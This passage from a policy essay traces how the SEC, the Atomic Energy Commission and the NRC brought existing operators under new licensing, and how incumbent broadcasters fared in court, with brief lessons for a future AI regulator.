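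Congress had fixed the end date for temporary registration, but the SEC could extend it by using a separate power in the Act to exempt securities from particular requirements "for stated periods". The SEC still held most companies to mid-July, whereas the Federal Radio Commission's extensions for ship and amateur stations ran until the end of 1928. Having a specific date in the statute probably helped limit the SEC's extensions, because the agency had to justify missing it.

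To keep to this schedule, the SEC could give the filings only what it called a "cursory study" for obvious errors and deficiencies before July 15, and it left the detailed examination until afterwards. A company could therefore receive permanent registration before anyone at the SEC had read its disclosures closely.

Many companies objected to publishing what they had filed. Congress had exempted trade secrets from the filings, and the SEC let companies submit other sensitive material separately with a request for confidentiality. By November 1, 1935, it had received 529 such requests. The SEC kept the material confidential unless it decided that disclosure was in the public interest. It could therefore collect the information before settling every dispute about publication.

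### Securities traded without a listing

Exchanges also traded many securities that the issuing companies had never asked them to list. These companies had no agreement with the exchange and might publish little about their finances. Congress could hardly make the exchange responsible for disclosures that only the company could provide, but an immediate ban on trading would have hurt investors who already owned the securities.

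The Act's grandfather clause, section 12(f), let an exchange continue trading an unlisted security until June 1, 1936, if it had admitted the security before March 1, 1934. Until July 1, 1935, an exchange could also trade a security that was registered on another exchange and had been listed there on March 1, 1934. Published quotations had to distinguish unlisted securities from fully listed ones. Securities that kept their old unlisted status counted as "registered", so the rules on credit and manipulation applied to them, but the SEC could exempt their issuers from the disclosure requirements.

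In its first year, the SEC received 2,808 applications to continue or extend unlisted trading and granted 2,776. Eligibility depended on dates rather than on the quality of the security, so the high approval rate is unsurprising. Companies and others objected in about 100 cases.

Congress had not decided what should happen when the permission ended. It told the SEC to study unlisted trading and report by January 3, 1936, which left five months for new legislation. In a February letter to Senator James Byrnes, the SEC (1936) recommended letting the older unlisted trading continue indefinitely. It conceded that none of these securities met the Act's standards for exchange trading, but argued that ending the permission would deprive thousands of investors of the market they were used to and cut the business of the smaller exchanges, often disastrously.

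The letter also proposed three other kinds of unlisted trading, each dependent on some public source of information. For example, an exchange could trade a stock that was fully listed elsewhere if enough people nearby owned and traded it. The SEC based these proposals on the principle that a company's failure to apply for a listing should not by itself prevent trading. For the older securities, it said it was guided entirely by practical considerations.

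The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for continuation of trading in unlisted securities* (1936) let the older trading continue. It became law on May 27, five days before the permission was due to expire. The exchanges did not have to apply again because the amendment treated applications that the SEC had already approved as approved under the new provision, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 78l–1*.

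That autumn, Saperstein (1936), in *Report to National Emergency Council*, counted 2,522 unlisted admissions on 14 registered exchanges, including some securities more than once. Since the amendment, dealers had applied to end unlisted trading in four cases and an issuer in one, and the SEC had started one case itself. Exchanges had asked to add 31 securities listed elsewhere, 25 of them in Pittsburgh. The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* again let exchanges continue their existing unlisted trading.

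The end date in the 1934 Act thus failed to end the practice. The SEC's argument was about investors' habits and exchanges' income, and it would have been just as strong two years later. The backdated cutoff worked better because it kept exchanges from adding obscure securities while the bill was pending. Congress asked for a study instead of using the two years to make the companies disclose more or to move investors to another market, which were probably the only ways to end the trading.

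### Existing margin loans

Investors often bought stock "on margin", borrowing part of the price from a broker with the stock as collateral. Congress blamed excessive credit for some of the speculation before the 1929 crash and told the Federal Reserve Board to limit such credit. The Act's standard limited a new loan to 55 percent of the stock's current price or its lowest price in the past three years, whichever was higher, up to a maximum of 75 percent of the current price. For a share now worth $100, the limit was $70 if the three-year low was $70, and $55 if the low was $40. The Board could set stricter or looser limits.

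Congress made the three-year test easier at the start. Until July 1936, only prices since July 1, 1933, counted, which kept the very low prices of 1932 out of the calculation and allowed larger loans.

Loans made before the Act became law were exempt until July 1, 1937, even if the lender renewed them. Applying the new limits at once could have forced borrowers to repay or sell their stock, perhaps all at the same time. But the Board could make rules to stop a borrower from using an old loan to buy more stock, swap one stock for another, or withdraw money.

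The cutoff for this exemption was June 6, 1934, nearly four months before the credit limits took effect. Loans made over the summer would not get the three-year exemption, so brokers had little to gain by rushing to make them. The Board could still let brokers carry accounts that fell short of the new requirements for a limited time. The three-year exemption was the best designed of the Act's concessions to incumbents because it protected borrowers from a sudden demand for repayment without letting exempt lending grow.

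### Brokers and dealers outside the exchanges

Brokers and dealers also traded securities directly with each other and with customers, in the over-the-counter market. No central body could apply on behalf of everyone in this market, so Congress set no date for registration. Section 15 only made it unlawful to break whatever rules the SEC adopted, which meant an over-the-counter firm did not need to register until the SEC required it.

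The SEC first studied the states' licensing laws for brokers, known as blue-sky laws. On May 6, 1935, it issued rules that would take effect on January 1, 1936, fifteen months after the deadline for exchanges. It had received 3,488 applications by the end of June and 5,080 by November 1. The SEC checked whether the people in charge of each firm had a criminal conviction or were under a court order because of their securities business, and it expected to hold many hearings on whether to refuse registration. Checking some five thousand firms was a much bigger job than reading the rules of 43 exchanges, which probably explains much of the delay.

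The 1936 law registered these firms by statute. Under a provision preserved in the U.S. Code (2011), a firm whose registration was in effect on May 27, 1936, counted as registered under the new section. These firms had already gone through the SEC's application process and did not have to repeat it. The similar provision for unlisted securities was much more generous, because it preserved approvals based only on dates.

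### Inspection through the exchanges

Section 17 required every registered exchange, every member of one, and every broker or dealer that traded through a member to keep the records the SEC prescribed. The SEC could make reasonable examinations of these records at any time. Members did not have to register with the SEC themselves, but they became subject to inspection when their exchange registered. About two dozen exchange applications therefore gave the SEC access to the books of all the firms on those exchanges.

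The section covered over-the-counter firms that made markets through the mails, whether or not they had registered. It did not cover exempt exchanges, though the SEC could inspect them when considering their applications and subpoena records in an investigation.

In its first year, the SEC examined 197 firms to check whether they followed the Federal Reserve Board's credit rules. It watched the ticker, the running record of prices in New York, and made every exchange supply a list of each day's transactions. It also investigated possible manipulation in 67 securities and received about 380 reports a week on trading by exchange members.

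### Leaving daily enforcement to the exchanges

Each exchange had promised to enforce the Act against its own members, so the SEC did not have to supervise every broker itself in October 1934, which it could not have done. Most exchanges already had rules and committees for disciplining members. The SEC could suspend or withdraw an exchange's registration for failing to enforce the Act, expel a member for violating it, or change an exchange's rules on matters such as trading hours and commissions. Before changing a rule, it had to ask the exchange to make the change and hold a hearing if the exchange refused.

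In practice the SEC relied mainly on recommendations. It studied trading in New York, drew up trading rules, and recommended them to all registered exchanges. Sixteen had adopted them by June 1935, some with changes. It also sent Congress eleven recommendations on how exchanges should govern themselves, and the New York Stock Exchange and the New York Curb Exchange adopted at least some of them. Kennedy told the National Emergency Council, which coordinated New Deal agencies, that the SEC was enforcing only the specific provisions of the Act while it studied the rest. He wanted to avoid "unnecessary dislocation of the security business".

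The exchanges also did much of the paperwork. According to Saperstein, members of the two main New York exchanges filed nearly 50,000 reports on their own trading between late March and late September 1936. The exchanges compiled the figures, and the SEC published them.

This arrangement let the SEC cover almost all exchange trading within months, but it depended on organizations run by the people the SEC was supposed to regulate. The SEC Historical Society describes Kennedy's cooperative approach as productive but unable to break the hold of the "exclusive club" that governed the New York Stock Exchange.

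### Richard Whitney

Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange when Congress was drafting the Act, warned the drafters that they were making a great mistake and called the exchange "a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. In March 1938 his brokerage firm failed, and it emerged that he had been stealing from customers.

The SEC Historical Society reports that Whitney had for years illegally used securities from his wife's trust as collateral for loans. Thirty-one of his loans, totaling $8,284,000, came due in late 1937. He had also taken securities from the exchange's Gratuity Fund, which paid benefits to the families of dead members. His brother George, a partner in the bank J.P. Morgan, lent him $1,082,000 that November so he could return them. George had borrowed the money from another Morgan partner, Thomas Lamont,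 and told him in general terms about the trouble, according to Time, but neither man warned the exchange.

According to Time's *Business*, the exchange had long required financial statements from members that dealt with the public, but it did not require them from firms like Whitney's, which dealt with brokers and banks, until late 1937. The first was due on February 15, 1938. Whitney asked for more time, and when his figures arrived the exchange sent its accountant to check them. The exchange would not say what had alerted it, so the new requirement may not fully explain why it investigated. Still, Whitney's firm collapsed within weeks of having to file a routine report. A draft SEC report (1938) criticized the exchange's former rules and management for their limited means of detecting insolvency and misconduct.

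The SEC was partly responsible. It could have examined Whitney's records from October 1934, because he was a member of a registered exchange. But its early examinations of member firms covered loans to customers, which would not necessarily reveal whether a firm was solvent or still held its customers' securities. Congress had also let the SEC limit a broker's debts relative to its capital and restrict how brokers pledged customers' securities as collateral. In mid-1935 the SEC was still studying both and had issued no rules on either.

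The aftermath of the failure did more damage to the case for self-policing. In November 1938 the SEC sent its evidence to the exchange, including testimony from people who had known about Whitney's difficulties. In the covering letter, the SEC (1938) said that only the exchange could decide whether anyone had broken the exchange's rules. On December 14 the exchange's board considered the matter for at least two hours, with 29 members present. The exchange's president told the SEC (1938) that the board had voted to discipline nobody and investigate no further. The one dissenter was Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, who sat on the board as a public representative.

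The Act gave the SEC little power to respond. It could punish an exchange for failing to enforce the Act or the SEC's rules, but here members were accused of keeping quiet about a colleague, which at most broke the exchange's rules. In a draft statement quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, the SEC wrote that the decision did not prove self-regulation impossible. It said the right balance between the exchanges and the government would come only when the rules applied "to the little fellow and the big shot alike".

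One fraud cannot show that federal inspectors would have done better than the exchange, especially since the SEC had the power to inspect Whitney's firm and did not catch him. It does suggest that the power to inspect is of limited use until firms must also file regular reports that inspectors can use to decide where to look. The case also shows a weakness in delegating oversight to the exchange, which was willing to investigate a failing firm but not to punish prominent people for staying silent.

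The scandal's effect on reform is harder to judge, because an exchange committee had already proposed a paid president, more technical staff and more democratic governance in January 1938, and the exchange endorsed the plan before Whitney's failure. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, told Time that the reformers had already won. Traflet notes in *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* that the exchange remained a self-regulatory organization even after the New Deal reforms.

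In June 1938, three months after Whitney's failure, the U.S. Congress' *Maloney Act* (1938) extended self-regulation to the over-the-counter market by providing for associations of brokers and dealers that would discipline their own members under SEC oversight. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC was usually willing to leave much of the work to such bodies for almost four decades. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-29* (1975) made the SEC's authority over them uniform.

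## How the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 licensed a field the government had owned

Radio stations and stock exchanges were already private businesses when Congress began licensing them. Nuclear energy, by contrast, began as a secret weapons program, and the government kept nearly all of it for itself from 1946 to 1954. When Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, the main incumbent was the government's own Atomic Energy Commission, along with the companies that ran the Commission's plants.

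### The monopoly of 1946

The 1946 law, which Udell (1976) reprints in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*, made the Commission the exclusive owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The only exception was for research installations too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Congress also took title to all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers later made. It promised owners just compensation and gave them sixty days before possession without the Commission's authorization became unlawful.

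A company could, in principle, get a license to use atomic energy. Before issuing one for an industrial use, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had ninety days in session to react. A license also could not cover any activity that produced fissionable material as a byproduct, except in research or at the Commission's own plants. Ordinary uranium-fueled reactors make plutonium as they run, so this ruled out nearly every private power reactor.

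Congress made some allowance for people already in the field. Prospectors kept valid uranium claims on public land that predated the Act. The Commission could continue its contracts with the companies that ran its plants. Scientists and engineers now needed an FBI investigation before they could see secret data, but those who already had access through the Manhattan District, the Army's bomb project, could keep it until their investigations were finished. This was in effect a temporary license for individuals, and without it much of the weapons work would probably have stopped during the investigations.

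### Who was operating in 1954

By 1954 hospitals and laboratories had been receiving radioisotopes from the government's reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for eight years. Private companies mined and milled uranium. Universities did nuclear research, and North Carolina State College had been running its own small reactor since September 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission's contractors ran by far the largest operations, making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons in government-owned plants.

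The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* required a license to build, acquire or possess a reactor or a plant for producing special nuclear material, the new name for fissionable material. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The Act had no general grace period and hardly needed one, because almost everyone in the field either fell outside the requirement or already depended on the Atomic Energy Commission's permission.

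Under Section 110, contractors needed no license to build or run a facility, or to process nuclear material, "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". Congress made a similar exception for military reactors. The contracts served many of the same purposes as a license, since each one had to require the company to report to the Commission, admit its inspectors and follow its safety rules. But the Commission owned the plants, was their customer and also regulated their safety, so being strict about safety meant producing less.

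Isotope users already needed the Commission's approval before 1954. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission distributed radioisotopes to applicants and had to recall them from anyone who ignored its safety standards. The 1954 Act turned this into a licensing system with specific and general licenses, and let the Commission exempt materials or users that posed no unreasonable risk. A hospital that already had the Commission's approval therefore dealt with the same regulator and similar requirements. The Act covered only isotopes produced by making or using special nuclear material, which in practice meant isotopes from reactors. Radium and isotopes made in particle accelerators stayed outside federal licensing for another half century.

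Congress kept its 1946 rule for uranium. A company could mine ore without a license but needed one to transfer or receive it after it was mined, so the requirement fell on mills and on the mines that sold to them. Miners gained from the new law, which validated earlier mining claims that the 1946 Act had put in doubt and let landholders apply for new titles where the old ones had reserved the uranium for the government. The Commission wanted as much uranium as it could get, and an incumbent whose output the government needs is well placed to ask for favorable terms.

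The 1946 Act had required no license for research on using atomic energy, but the 1954 Act required one for research reactors, so university researchers lost an exemption. Judging by the wording of the two Acts, North Carolina State's reactor was one of very few facilities, and possibly the only one, that had run lawfully without a license and now needed one. Congress softened the change by telling the Commission to regulate research only as much as safety and security required.

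Congress also provided for people who might become incumbents later. The Commission could designate further substances as special nuclear material if the President agreed in writing and a congressional committee had been notified. The United States would then own those substances and pay the previous owners just compensation. An owner who thought the offer too low could take 75 percent of it at once and sue for more. Broadcasters had to sign away their claims to wavelengths and got nothing. Congress probably could not have taken nuclear materials without paying, because a stock of metal is plainly property, whereas it was doubtful that a claim to a wavelength was.

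### The first rules and licenses

The Commission published its main rules for licensing reactors in January 1956, about seventeen months after the Act. It had already licensed a research reactor at Pennsylvania State University in 1955. In May 1956 it issued construction permits for two large power stations, Consolidated Edison's Indian Point in New York and Commonwealth Edison's Dresden in Illinois. General Electric's small reactor at Vallecitos, California, received the first operating license for a power reactor in August 1957.

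General Electric had been running the Commission's plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, since 1946, but the reactors that needed licenses were all new, and the licensing procedure suited new plants. An applicant first got a construction permit. After construction, the Commission issued an operating license only if it found that the plant matched the application and would operate lawfully. The Commission could therefore object before a plant ran, which a regulator cannot do when the plant is already operating.

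The contractor exclusion also applied in the new commercial field. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957 without a license because the Commission owned the reactor and the Duquesne Light Company ran it under contract.

The Act had a separate commercial license, but the Commission could issue one only after finding in writing that the type of reactor had "practical value" for industry. It never made that finding for power reactors, and licensed them as research and development instead. The growing power industry therefore operated under a section that required the Commission to regulate as lightly as it safely could. Congress did not drop the required finding until December 1970, according to the list of amendments in Udell. Categories meant for an experimental stage can evidently outlast it if the regulator must make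 a formal decision to move firms out of them.

In June 1972, Congress authorized temporary operating licenses for power reactors under certain circumstances. A court had ruled the year before that the Atomic Energy Commission's environmental reviews were inadequate, and the more thorough reviews that followed were delaying plants nearly ready to run.

The United States still owned the fuel, because Congress did not allow private ownership until August 1964. If the Commission revoked a license, it could take the fuel back immediately. It could therefore identify its licensees easily and stop a reactor without first winning a lawsuit. An AI regulator would supply nothing that most developers need, so it would have to rely on the license both to identify them and to make them comply.

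The 1954 transition was smooth partly because Congress had left out the largest existing operations. This postponed the problem of licensing them, which returned nearly forty years later for uranium enrichment. Enrichment and two other cases under the same Act are better evidence than the 1954 transition on how to bring running operations under a new regulator.

### The enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth

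In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the enrichment plants eventually went to the Department of Energy. Two of these plants, near Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, concentrated uranium for reactor fuel by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, a process called gaseous diffusion. The department both owned the plants and oversaw their safety.

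The Energy Policy Act of 1992 created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government company that would lease the government's uranium enrichment plants and later pass to private investors. The act also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) two years to write safety standards for the plants. In its proposed rules, the NRC (1994) acknowledged that the plants had been designed before the requirement existed and had run safely for about forty years, but it still based the rules on comparable requirements for its other licensees.

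Congress did not expect the plants to meet the standards at once. Under what is now *42 USC 2297f*, USEC needed a periodic certificate of compliance instead of a license. It could operate the plants only if the NRC found them in compliance or approved a plan to bring them into compliance. The Department of Energy had to write the plan, which made sense because it knew the plants best. But as their owner, the department also had an interest in keeping them open, so the NRC's approval was an important check.

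USEC took over the plants on July 1, 1993, and the department kept overseeing their safety while the NRC wrote its rules and reviewed the applications. The NRC (1996) issued the first certificates on November 26, 1996, after denying petitions to review its decision. It took over as regulator on March 3, 1997, more than four years after the Act. The certificates made the plants subject to inspection, as a license does for a reactor, and the NRC stationed resident inspectors at both.

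According to Travers (1998), *Report to Congress on the Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, the compliance plans listed, for each shortcoming, the NRC requirement, how the plant fell short, why it could safely keep running in the meantime, and what USEC would do by what date. Of the 99 items in the two plans, 36 were substantially the same at both plants. The last row below comes from the NRC's report of the same title for the following five years.

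| Compliance plan items | Paducah | Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|
| Minor gaps in established programs | 8 | 10 |
| Equipment that needed upgrading | 18 | 8 |
| Safety programs not yet fully in place | 27 | 28 |
| **Total** | **53** | **46** |
| Complete by September 30, 1998, according to USEC | 49 | 40 |
| Complete by September 30, 2003 | 53 | 45 |

More than half of the items concerned programs such as training, maintenance and record keeping, but the equipment problems were more worrying. Uranium arrived as a solid in cylinders holding 10 to 14 tons, and workers heated it in large steel vessels called autoclaves to turn it into gas. The NRC wanted better valves and alarms on the autoclaves in case a cylinder leaked. It let USEC operate them with extra precautions until the upgrades were done.

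At Paducah, the Department of Energy had discovered that an earthquake weaker than the one it used to evaluate the plant could seriously damage two of the main buildings. USEC had to strengthen them by June 30, 1999, and until then it had to limit how it ran the process so that an earthquake would release less gas. In 1998 it told the NRC that it would miss the deadline, though it eventually finished the work. The operating limits made the delay a burden on USEC too. Such interim restrictions are useful in a transition plan because an incumbent without them has little reason to hurry.

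The 1998 figures were also too favorable. NRC inspections and USEC's own audits found that the company had reported some Portsmouth items as complete when they were not. For example, it had not updated all the emergency information for its buildings or fully carried out its program for preventing accidental chain reactions. The NRC cited USEC for a violation, and the company agreed to recheck most of the Portsmouth items. USEC had reported 40 of the 45 items complete, but the NRC later counted eight as completed after September 1998, so at least three must have been reopened. One of these, on controlling changes to the plant, got a new deadline of November 2002, six years after the certificate.

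By September 2003 the only item still open concerned two autoclaves at Portsmouth that USEC no longer used. The justification for running them without upgrades had expired, so USEC could not restart them until it made the upgrades. The NRC reported no significant release of radioactive material at either plant in the preceding five years. That suggests it was reasonable to let the plants keep running, although plants with a good record beforehand might have done as well under the old regulator.

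Two other choices made the transfer easier. The Department of Energy remained responsible for cleaning up conditions that predated the lease, so USEC did not take on forty years of earlier waste. The department also continued to regulate the parts of Portsmouth that held highly enriched uranium until October 2000. USEC became a private company in July 1998, and the NRC let it keep the certificates, which still included the unfinished plans.

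Neither plant closed for failing to comply. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in May 2001 for economic reasons. According to the NRC, gaseous diffusion had ended in the United States by July 2013. The agency terminated the two certificates in 2011 and 2015. The threat of closure was probably never very credible, since these were the country's only enrichment plants for most of this period. The plans worked because they had specific dates and inspectors checked the results.

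### Accelerator-produced materials

The next group was much larger and more scattered. Hospitals use isotopes from particle accelerators in PET scans, which show how organs are working. Before 2005, the states regulated these isotopes, along with radium. In *Requirements for Expanded Definition of Byproduct Material* (2007), the NRC explained that 34 states had agreements to license reactor isotopes in its place, and regulated accelerator isotopes in much the same way. Of the other 16, some had their own licensing systems, while others only registered users and generally did little to oversee them.

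The Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005, put these materials under the NRC. Congress gave the relevant section no effective date, so it applied immediately, although the NRC had no rules for the materials. The NRC noted in *Energy Policy Act of 2005 Requirements* (2005) that anyone using them could have been in "technical violation" of the Atomic Energy Act. On August 31, it used a power in the same law to suspend the new requirements until August 7, 2009, at the latest, and let the states continue regulating. The NRC called this a waiver, but here the government temporarily gave up its own claim, whereas broadcasters had given up theirs in the waiver they signed.

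Congress had allowed eighteen months for the new rules, but the NRC took nearly twenty-six. Because of the suspension, the delay did not harm users, and the NRC did not have to process applications from every affected hospital, laboratory and pharmacy before it knew what to require.

The NRC then ended the suspension in stages, as set out in its *Notification of the Plan for the Transition of Regulatory Authority* (2007). The suspension ended first for federal agencies and Native American tribes, in November 2007, and then for groups of states on similar terms, with about six months' notice where possible. Users with an NRC license had six months to request an amendment, and those without one had twelve months to apply. Users who met their deadline could keep working while their applications were pending. According to Health Imaging's *NRC takes control over certain radioactive materials*,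 Vermont, West Virginia, Idaho, Missouri, South Dakota and Guam changed over on a September 30, which must have been in 2008.

Most states could avoid the change altogether. If a state already had an agreement with the NRC, its governor could certify that the state had an adequate program for the new materials and intended to continue it. The NRC would normally accept the certification based on its earlier reviews of the state's program, so users there kept the same regulator. The NRC thus treated the state agencies as incumbents too, which saved it a great deal of work.

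The NRC also exempted physicians, pharmacists, dentists, podiatrists and radiation safety officers from its training requirements if they had worked only with the newly covered materials during the suspension and their duties did not change significantly. It reasoned that they needed much the same safety knowledge as people who handled reactor isotopes, and it worried about interrupting medical care. Fluorine-18 loses half its radioactivity in 1.8 hours and oxygen-15 in two minutes, so a hospital cannot stockpile them to use while its pharmacist is in training.

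In one case the NRC changed its rules to fit what incumbents were already doing. Neighboring hospitals and universities often shared an accelerator to make radioactive drugs, which they passed to each other without selling them. The existing rules allowed only commercial suppliers to distribute such drugs to medical users, so extending them unchanged would have accidentally banned a useful practice. The NRC instead created a new authorization for these groups, with similar standards for labeling, shielding and measuring doses.

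The suspension expired by law in August 2009, four years after the Act. The guidance index on the NRC's *Resources & Tools* page lists a 2009 memorandum on handling violations of the new requirements, so the agency evidently expected some users to have missed them. Even so, this was the easiest of the three transfers because the hazards were familiar, most users already answered to a competent state agency, and the NRC was not trying to reduce the number of users or make them rebuild anything.

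### Reactors older than the safety standards

Reactor owners had licenses from the start, but the standards changed after they had built their plants. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted general design criteria, which set minimum requirements for such things as emergency cooling, containment and earthquake protection. By then it had licensed more than a dozen power reactors and issued construction permits for dozens more. Rebuilding all of them to meet the criteria would have been extremely expensive, and some parts of a finished plant were physically impractical to rebuild.

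The NRC began a Systematic Evaluation Program in 1977 to find out how far the oldest plants fell short. It chose eleven plants and completed the review for ten, after the owner of Dresden 1 shut that reactor down. The ten were Big Rock Point, Dresden 2, Ginna, Haddam Neck, La Crosse, Millstone 1, Oyster Creek, Palisades, San Onofre 1 and Yankee Rowe. Several were still running on provisional operating licenses, which had lasted much longer than intended.

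Reviewers compared the plants with current standards on 137 topics. Where a plant differed, they asked whether it achieved similar protection in another way. They then considered the plant's remaining differences together, so that the owner could make one set of changes without repeatedly shutting down. This also helped ensure that a fix for one problem did not create another. The NRC published most of its assessments in the early 1980s. Many differences needed no action. For others, the NRC required new equipment, different procedures or further analysis. It identified 27 topics that had led to changes at one or more of the ten plants and that it thought worth considering at other old reactors.

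No plant lost its license as a direct result of the program. In 1992, after studying what an exemption would cover, the NRC permanently exempted reactors with construction permits from before May 21, 1971, from having to meet the general design criteria as such. It reasoned that earlier reviews and later specific requirements had already made these plants safe enough. Ginna and Dresden 2 were still operating in the 2020s.

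The 1954 Act left every license open to backfits, but in 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule to limit them to changes that would add substantial protection. The rule did little to restrain the commission's successor, the NRC, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC ordered many changes in quick succession, and owners complained that nobody was weighing the costs.

In 1985 the NRC made the rule much stricter. Before ordering a backfit, its staff must now show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The staff does not have to pass this test when a change is needed to:

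- bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements or the owner's written commitments;
- ensure adequate protection of public health and safety;
- define or redefine what level of protection counts as adequate.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the 1985 version of the rule. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with the exceptions stated explicitly, and the court upheld it in 1989.

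The rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas in 1928 the Federal Radio Commission had made stations prove they deserved to continue. For improvements beyond adequate protection, it works much like a grandfather clause, since an existing plant can keep an older design that the NRC would not approve in a new one. Changing a finished plant costs more than changing a design on paper and can introduce new faults, which is the case for the rule. However, the benefits of preventing a rare accident are very hard to estimate, so a cost test may favor leaving plants as they are.

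The NRC has still been able to order major changes. After a 1975 fire disabled safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, it wrote fire protection rules and applied some of the most important ones to reactors licensed before 1979. It also granted many exemptions to owners who could show that another arrangement was good enough. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, it ordered every operating reactor to prepare for a prolonged loss of power. The NRC treated that order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. It exempted itself from the backfit rule for a second order, which required better instruments in used-fuel pools.

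## Whether incumbents can resist in court

An existing firm that loses out under a new licensing law can argue that the government has taken its property without paying for it, that the law unfairly changes the consequences of what the firm did earlier, or that the government cannot make it sign away rights in exchange for a license. The first two arguments rest mainly on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation and from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Broadcasters tried versions of all three arguments after 1927, but the few who won did so on other grounds.

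These arguments depend on Congress having authorized the license. Zenith won in 1926 because Congress had not given the secretary of commerce the powers he was using, and the 2026 federal actions on AI are open to the same objection.

### A station that kept broadcasting

A securities dealer and a ballroom owned WMBB-WOK, a 5,000-watt station near Chicago, and had been on the air since 1924. In 1927 they moved out of the city to reduce interference there, and built a new transmitter with the Federal Radio Commission's permission. Nobody had objected to how they ran the station, but the Commission wanted fewer stations and refused to renew their license. They kept broadcasting after it expired in 1928, and the government sued to stop them.

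Judge Wilkerson, who had ruled for Zenith, granted the injunction in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (N.D. Ill. 1929). He reasoned that when Congress regulates interstate commerce, it may impose without compensation any restriction that a state could impose under its police power (its general authority to protect health, safety and welfare). States had often shut people out of trades they already practiced. One of his examples was *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), in which the Supreme Court upheld a medical licensing law against a doctor already in practice. The law had a grandfather clause for doctors with ten years' experience, but Dent had about five.

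Wilkerson also doubted that a broadcaster owned anything the government could take. He described radio waves as intruders on other people's property with no right to arrive in a mob. By then the Commission had assigned the station's channel to two Texas stations. Any other station using it would have cut their service area from about 500,000 square miles to 18,000 or less.

The owners argued that the Commission's refusal was invalid. Wilkerson answered that an invalid refusal would still leave them without a license. An incumbent with a good objection therefore has to appeal and, unless a court grants interim relief, stop operating in the meantime.

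The owners lost again in *American Bond & Mortgage Co. v. United States* (7th Cir. 1931). They had spent more than $100,000, and they proposed that the stations still on the air compensate them. The court saw merit in the idea but found no right to compensation. It distinguished a 1922 case in which the Supreme Court had protected a coal company's land from excessive regulation, because the company had a vested right, while a broadcaster used the air only by permission and for a limited time. The owners had also not used the appeal that the Radio Act provided.

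On rehearing, the court added that the owners had accepted a license with its conditions, so they could not later assert rights they had surrendered to get it. It also said they would have lost even if they had never applied, because everyone who invested in broadcasting did so subject to reasonable regulation by Congress. The second reason matters more for a new licensing regime because it covers incumbents that have not yet accepted a license.

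### What existing stations could win

General Electric's station in Schenectady, WGY, did better. The Commission let it keep its frequency and its 50 kilowatts, but required it to stop broadcasting each night at sunset in Oakland, California, where another General Electric station used the same frequency. In January, that was 8:17 p.m. on average. General Electric argued that the limit deprived it of property. Martin, writing for the appeals court in Washington, replied that the limit would stand if it was reasonable and served the public.

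He then found that it was neither. More than two million people lived within 100 miles of WGY, and many of them relied on it. The company had reportedly invested $1.5 million, some of it in the early years of broadcasting, and had developed valuable equipment. The court ordered the Commission to restore the station's full hours. General Electric's history therefore counted in its favor, but as evidence of what the public would lose if the station's hours were cut.

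Few incumbents could repeat this victory. At the time, the court could replace the Commission's judgment with its own. The Supreme Court declined to review the case because the lower court had acted as a superior licensing agency, and Congress responded in 1930 by limiting appeals to questions of law.

Incumbents could still win on procedural grounds. In 1930 the Commission ordered WHAS, a station in Louisville, Kentucky, to change frequency on April 30 but offered it no hearing before June 17. In *Courier-Journal Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), the D.C. Circuit reversed the order and required the Commission to keep renewing the old license until it had held a hearing. The Commission had moved hundreds of stations in 1927 before hearing their objections, so that part of its transition might not have survived a determined challenge.

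In *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on how far the law protected existing stations. A station in Gary, Indiana, had applied for a frequency shared by two Chicago stations. One, WIBO, had operated since 1925, employed 55 people and had cost about $346,000. A church owned the other. Neither had broken any rule, but Illinois was 55 percent over its quota of radio facilities and Indiana was 22 percent under, so the Commission gave the frequency to the Gary station and ended both Chicago licenses.

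The appeals court had sided with the Chicago stations, reasoning that the Commission should not unnecessarily injure established stations that were serving their areas well. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Court held that broadcasters had made their investments and contracts subject to Congress's power. Otherwise, firms could put a field beyond regulation by entering it first. The Commission also did not have to follow the Act's revocation procedure, because the Chicago stations' last licenses were temporary and expressly subject to its decision on Gary's application. The ruling is the best judicial support for temporary licenses in a transition.

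The Court said that the "equities of existing stations" demanded consideration and that stations should not be victims of official favoritism, but it let the Commission decide how much weight those equities deserved. An incumbent therefore has no right to keep operating, though it can insist that the regulator consider its investment and can challenge a decision not supported by substantial evidence.

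All of these opinions relied to some extent on the shortage of frequencies, since protecting one station would have harmed others. If the businesses in an industry do not share a scarce resource, a government would have to rely more on cases like *Dent*, in which a state restricted a trade because unqualified people could do harm.

### Later tests for takings and retroactive burdens

The Supreme Court's main modern test for regulatory takings comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Court considered the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule interfered with its investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The owner lost, partly because it could still use the terminal as it always had. An incumbent denied a license has a better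 case on this point, because the law stops the existing use.

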